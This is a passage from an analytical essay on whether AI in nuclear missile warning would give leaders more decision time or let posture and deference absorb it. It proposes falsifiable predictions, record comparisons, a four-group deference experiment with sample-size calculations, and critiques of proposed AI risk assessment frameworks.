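A missile launch has either happened or it hasn't, and a false alarm is over within about half an hour, when nothing lands. A warning based on preparations may never be settled this way, because a leader can disperse his launchers before deciding whether to use them, then change his mind. If no attack follows, analysts may never learn whether the warning was wrong or the adversary backed down, so they can't easily measure the system's accuracy.

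Unlike a launch, preparations for an attack are reversible, since the adversary can call back a submarine or return a launcher to its garrison. A government that receives a false strategic warning has time to find the mistake, provided it hasn't done anything it can't undo.

Suppose a system detects 90% of real attack preparations and gives a false alert on 5% of days. In a severe crisis with a 1 in 1,000 daily chance of attack, only about 1 alert in 56 would be real. That would justify another look by an analyst or a phone call, but a government that attacked launchers on such evidence would almost always be wrong.

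A false strategic warning can also make a later missile alarm more dangerous. In the earlier example, an alarm from only one of two sensors was almost certainly false in peacetime but had even odds of being real in a severe crisis. Software that wrongly convinced officials they were in a crisis could lead them to take seriously an alarm they should have dismissed. Petrov's false alarm came only about six weeks before Able Archer.

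A strategic warning system would also give officers good reason to doubt a sudden report of a massive attack if it reliably showed that the adversary's submarines were in port and its launchers in their garrisons. This may be AI's most useful contribution before a launch, because it would help a president in the few minutes when a false alarm is most dangerous. The president couldn't rely on it completely, since an adversary could still attack with the part of its force that is always ready.

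### When early notice gives leaders more time

A leader's usable time runs from the first warning to the first action he can't reverse. He could have days if he responds by consulting, telephoning and protecting his forces, but if he plans to destroy launchers before they fire, he may have only the minutes in which a launcher is visible.

A leader who trusts his submarines to survive can wait to see whether the preparations lead to an attack, but one who expects to lose most of his weapons in a first strike may treat early warning as his last chance to use them. According to the Advisory Board, Soviet military writers in the 1980s taught that the side that launched massed nuclear strikes first had an overwhelming advantage. Earlier warning could lead a government that believes this to attack sooner.

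The other side also has to be able to tell a precaution from preparation for an attack. Governments could agree in advance to announce large exercises and to explain unusual movements when asked. They could also choose quieter measures, such as moving a successor to the president out of the capital instead of putting armed bombers in the air. None of these steps requires AI, but without them, better detection on both sides would lead each to notice more of the other's precautions and have more reasons to fear an attack.

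## What evidence could decide between the two sides

Supporters and critics of AI in missile warning mostly agree that software could finish an assessment sooner, but they disagree about what happens to the time saved. People could measure this, but so far hardly anyone has. After its 2025 workshop, the Federation of American Scientists wrote that the assumptions about decision time behind the push for AI had not been tested against other ways of getting the same benefits. It added that researchers could do much of the conceptual work without classified information.

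### Predictions that could fail

The claim that AI might lengthen or might compress decision time can't be wrong, because it fits every outcome. Each side needs to name a result that would count against it. Suppose a government introduces faster assessment and compares its records from before and after:

| What to measure | If leaders keep the time | If something uses it up | Who has the data |
|---|---|---|---|
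| Minutes from briefing to decision, in exercises | More | The same or fewer | Strategic Command and the Pentagon's command centre |
| Checks the leader asks for before deciding | More | The same or fewer | The same two |
| False alarms the leader rejects | More | The same or fewer | The same two, or researchers who run simulations |
| Latest minute at which a launch order can take effect | Unchanged | Earlier | War planners |
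| Steps between the sensor data and the briefing | No slow new steps | New steps that take as long as the time saved | Warning centres and software contractors |
| Rivals' missiles and launch plans | No change beyond existing trends | Missiles that arrive sooner, or plans to launch sooner | Intelligence agencies and, for some of it, analysts of commercial satellite images |

If presidents took two minutes longer to decide in exercises with a particular system, and the launch deadline hadn't moved, the critics would be wrong about that system. If both the briefing and the decision came 90 seconds sooner, the supporters would be wrong, because the president would not have used the extra time.

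No single row of the table is enough to decide between the two sides. A president who dismissed every warning would reject every false alarm, so the exercises would also need to simulate real attacks, and officers would have to count how many he recognized. Unchanged deliberation time counts against the supporters only if the software made the assessment faster, because otherwise the software didn't work.

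Evidence in the fourth row would replace one of the guesses in the earlier calculation of minutes kept. If AI saved 3 minutes and planners moved the deadline for a launch order 1 minute earlier, that change in posture would use up a third of the saving.

All of this depends on records of exercises held before the software is introduced. The United States still has time to collect them because, as Scharre and Depp noted, nuclear AI is not yet a priority at the Pentagon. Once every exercise includes the software, it will be much harder to compare decision times with and without it.

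### Who could look

The best evidence would come from classified exercises. If exercises follow the same scripts as real emergency conferences, officers could use the record of decisions to time each stage. They would need to note who played the president, since a stand-in who has played the role ten times may decide faster than someone new to the job. They would also need exercises that include false alarms.

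The government could publish how much deliberation time had changed without publishing the timings themselves. An adversary would learn little about when the president has to decide from, for example, a statement that deliberation had grown by a median of 40 seconds. Or Congress's audit agency, which reviewed NORAD's missile warning in 1981, could examine the records in secret and report only its conclusion.

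Historians could test the same predictions on the Cold War. Scripts from before and after 1970, when infrared satellites nearly doubled the warning time, might show whether planners gave the president more minutes to decide. Scripts from before and after October 1979 might show whether the new option to launch under attack reduced that time. The case for secrecy is weaker after nearly half a century, but the National Security Archive needed 12 years to get the review of the 1983 war scare released. These records would also be evidence about better sensors, which aren't quite the same as faster software.

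Published doctrine and budgets are available to anyone but are much weaker evidence. American doctrine is deliberately vague, and Hays notes that the Pentagon's rules for certifying nuclear command systems are classified. Spending is harder to disguise. If a government bought faster software and then paid for quicker launch procedures, that would suggest the time saved was being absorbed. Spending on hardened command posts or on training the president's advisers would suggest that it wanted its leader to be able to wait.

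Conventional operations could supply more data, since armed forces already use AI in them. According to Agahi, AI significantly reduced the time the US military needed for targeting in the 2026 war against Iran. She links the dangers of acting on AI assessments without verifying the underlying intelligence to the strike on an elementary school in Minab on 28 February, which killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Logs of how long staff examined each target, with and without AI, could show what they generally did with the time they saved, which a single strike can't.

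### Watching for a rival's reaction

The prediction about rivals is the hardest to test, because governments change their forces for many reasons and over many years. Chinese researchers have come close to making the prediction. According to *بكين تدق ناقوس الخطر.. «خوارزميات» واشنطن تزلزل الردع النووي*, an account of the New York Times investigation in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, researchers at the Academy of Military Science think faster American data fusion would force Chinese leaders to choose between launching on warning and risking the loss of their whole arsenal.

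If the researchers are right, China should put more missiles on alert as American software improves. But China was already moving towards launch on warning, and the Pentagon expects it to have about 1,000 warheads by 2030, according to Clubic, so growth to that level would not be evidence of a reaction to AI. Analysts would first have to write down the trend they expected, then look for departures from it that followed American deployments.

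Chinese leaders might instead add checks to their own system, even while they worried about the American one, if they took warnings about AI seriously. Clubic reports that two Chinese military institutes warned in 2026 that AI could amplify false information and disrupt decisions throughout the chain of command.

### An experiment open to anyone

Researchers don't need a security clearance to study deference. Existing experiments have tested machine advice and time limits, but none has varied both separately in a missile warning. A suitable design would use the illustrative time budget for a 30-minute flight, with participants playing the president. Researchers would assign each person at random to one of four groups:

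| | Launch deadline unchanged | Launch deadline 90 seconds earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Human officers assess the warning | 6 minutes to decide | 4.5 minutes |
| AI assesses it 90 seconds faster | 7.5 minutes | 6 minutes |

Two of the groups have 6 minutes, but one hears an AI's verdict and the other an officer's, so any difference between them must come from the source of the verdict. The two AI groups hear the same verdict but have different amounts of time, so any difference between them must come from the deadline.

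Each participant would face two warnings in random order, one real and one false, without knowing how many were real. All four groups would see the same wording and the same high confidence level for both warnings. Participants could then ask for checks, such as the latest radar report, the raw satellite reading or an adviser's view of whether an attack made political sense. Each answer would take 45 seconds to arrive, so checking would use up time, as it would in a real crisis. At least one check would expose the false alarm, for example by showing that the radars had found nothing.

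Researchers would record how many minutes participants used, how many checks they requested and whether they believed the false alarm. They should ask separately whether participants would launch, because a person who believes a warning may still decide to wait.

Supporters of AI should expect the group with 7.5 minutes to use more time than the officers' group with 6 minutes, ask for more checks, and accept fewer false alarms as real. Critics who worry about deference should expect the AI groups to decide sooner and check less, whatever the deadline. Critics who worry about launch posture should expect AI to help only while the deadline stays the same, and not after it changes.

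It's quite possible that saving 90 seconds would make no difference to anyone, in which case much of the dispute would be about an amount of time too small to matter. Researchers could repeat the experiment with larger savings to find out how many minutes it takes to change people's behaviour.

Researchers impose the earlier deadline in this experiment, so they can't learn whether a government would do so. Half the simulated warnings are real, because participants who saw only false ones would learn to reject them all. Almost every warning in real life is false, so participants will probably accept more false alarms than a president would. The differences between groups are therefore more trustworthy than the rates themselves. The experiment also makes the AI exactly as accurate as the officers. With a more accurate AI, fewer false alarms would reach the president, and engineers would have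 to measure that effect separately.

### How many people it would take

Suppose 30% of participants in one group accept the false alarm, and researchers want to be able to detect a fall to 15% in another. With p₁ and p₂ for the two rates, the number of people needed in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The figure 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, which means that if the two groups really behaved alike, the test would report a difference only 5% of the time. The figure 0.84 sets the power at 80%, the chance of detecting the fall if it is real. Putting in the rates gives:

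n = 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.1275) / 0.0225 = 117.6

That rounds up to 118 people per group, or 472 for all four.

This is enough to compare one group with another. Showing that an earlier deadline cancels the benefit of AI requires more people, because researchers must compare the effect of AI under one deadline with its effect under the other. If acceptance fell to 15% only in the group with 7.5 minutes and stayed at 30% in the other three, they would need about 265 people per group, or 1,060 in all.

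Detecting smaller effects requires far more participants. The West Point cadets in the aircraft experiment followed wrong advice about 8% of the time. If officials started from a similar rate and AI halved it to 4%, researchers would need about 550 people per group to detect the change. Decision time is easier to study because researchers record a number of minutes for each participant instead of a yes or no. If decision times had a standard deviation of 2 minutes, 63 people per group would be enough to detect a difference of one minute.

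Students and volunteers could fill these groups, but there are too few serving senior officials to do so. Probably only a few dozen people at any time would join a real emergency conference. The 117 British members of Parliament who answered the survey on automated launch would almost fill one of the four groups. The congressionally required study of presidential decision time drew on interviews with 33 experts, including former officials. Many serving officials would also have good reason to refuse, since a record of how they respond to a nuclear warning could embarrass them or help an adversary.

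Testing officials in groups, as they would work in a crisis, makes the shortage of participants worse, because six people who discuss a warning and reach one decision count as one observation. With 118 six-person conferences in each of the four conditions, the experiment would need 2,832 people.

Researchers could use fewer participants by testing each official both with and without AI. About 125 people would then be enough to detect the fall from 30% to 15%, even if each person's two answers were unrelated, compared with 236 split between two groups. But an official who had just learned that one warning was false would probably be suspicious of the next.

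A better compromise might be to run the full experiment on junior officers and civilians, then repeat it with a small group of former officials to see whether they behave very differently. If 30 former officials all rejected the false alarm, researchers could be 95% confident that fewer than about 10% of such people would accept it, but they couldn't tell whether AI had lowered that rate.

### Formal assessments without a clock

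Governments could require tests like these before they install an automated system. *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration*, a Federation of American Scientists memo by a policy fellow, has the most detailed proposal. Five American bodies would write a common framework for AI in nuclear command and warhead maintenance. They include Strategic Command, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA and the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the warheads. Strategic Command and the Pentagon's digital and AI office would then apply the framework.

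The memo proposes three kinds of test. Evaluators would measure how often a model confidently presents false content when given data like those it would handle in service. They would check for automation bias by having operators use the software in realistic conditions, including when tired, distracted or under pressure. They would also simulate attacks on the software to see how it and its operators respond.

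These are sensible tests, though the one for false content suits chatbots better than software that classifies missile tracks. The memo also lists extra time for decision-makers among the possible benefits of AI in early warning, but none of the three tests would measure it, so a system could pass them all and still leave a president with less time than before. The operator tests already put people under pressure, so evaluators would only have to time them with and without the software and count the checks they made.

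Hays places automated threat assessment in his highest risk category partly because of the loss of decision time. He recommends putting resilience ahead of speed and conducting independent audits that include deliberate attempts to make the software fail. To use his category as a test, though, officials would need a threshold, such as a minimum of 6 minutes for deliberation in a given scenario.

According to Hays, nuclear engineers designed permissive action links, the electronic locks on most American nuclear weapons, partly to slow the process so that people could make a final check.

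Congress has addressed how to assess military AI in general. Section 1533 of the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2026 sets up a team to write a standard framework for assessing the Pentagon's AI models, according to ARI, an advocacy group. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that the legislation would also create a steering committee on advanced AI. The committee's work would feed into a strategy that considers how AI affects commanders and whether people can override it. An override is necessary, but it doesn't guarantee that a commander will have enough time to use it.

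Measuring decision time in minutes would also let officials compare AI with other ways of gaining time, as the Federation's workshop report recommends. Error rates alone would not show whether, for example, a better briefing display saved more time than faster analysis.

### Why one answer may not fit everywhere

If American exercises showed that presidents kept every minute AI saved and used it well, that would be good evidence about a 30-minute missile flight but very weak evidence about a 15-minute one. With the shorter flight, the time budget leaves at most 30 seconds to decide in time to save the silo missiles, and a president who deliberates well with 7.5 minutes might not deliberate at all in so little time.

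The result might not apply to China either, because a country that is still acquiring the option to launch on warning has more reason to move its deadline than one that already has that option. Decision-making also differs, since an American president would normally hear from several advisers, while participants in the Federation's workshop thought that, because Xi Jinping has consolidated power, much in China would depend on whether he was willing to trust AI's judgments.

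All of Britain's nuclear missiles are on submarines, and the prime minister writes each captain a letter with instructions in case all communications are lost. A British leader has no silo missiles to launch before an attack destroys them, so if an experiment found that faster assessment greatly helped an American president, the benefit to a British prime minister would probably be smaller. A country that feared losing its whole arsenal in one strike would be under the most pressure to launch quickly.

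Even within one country, a result could go out of date. A rival may field a new missile, or a software update could change how often the program is wrong. Officers who check a new program carefully may also stop doing so after a few years without an error, which an experiment lasting an afternoon would be too short to reveal. Officials would have to repeat the measurements after each major change to the software, the launch plan or the rival's missiles.
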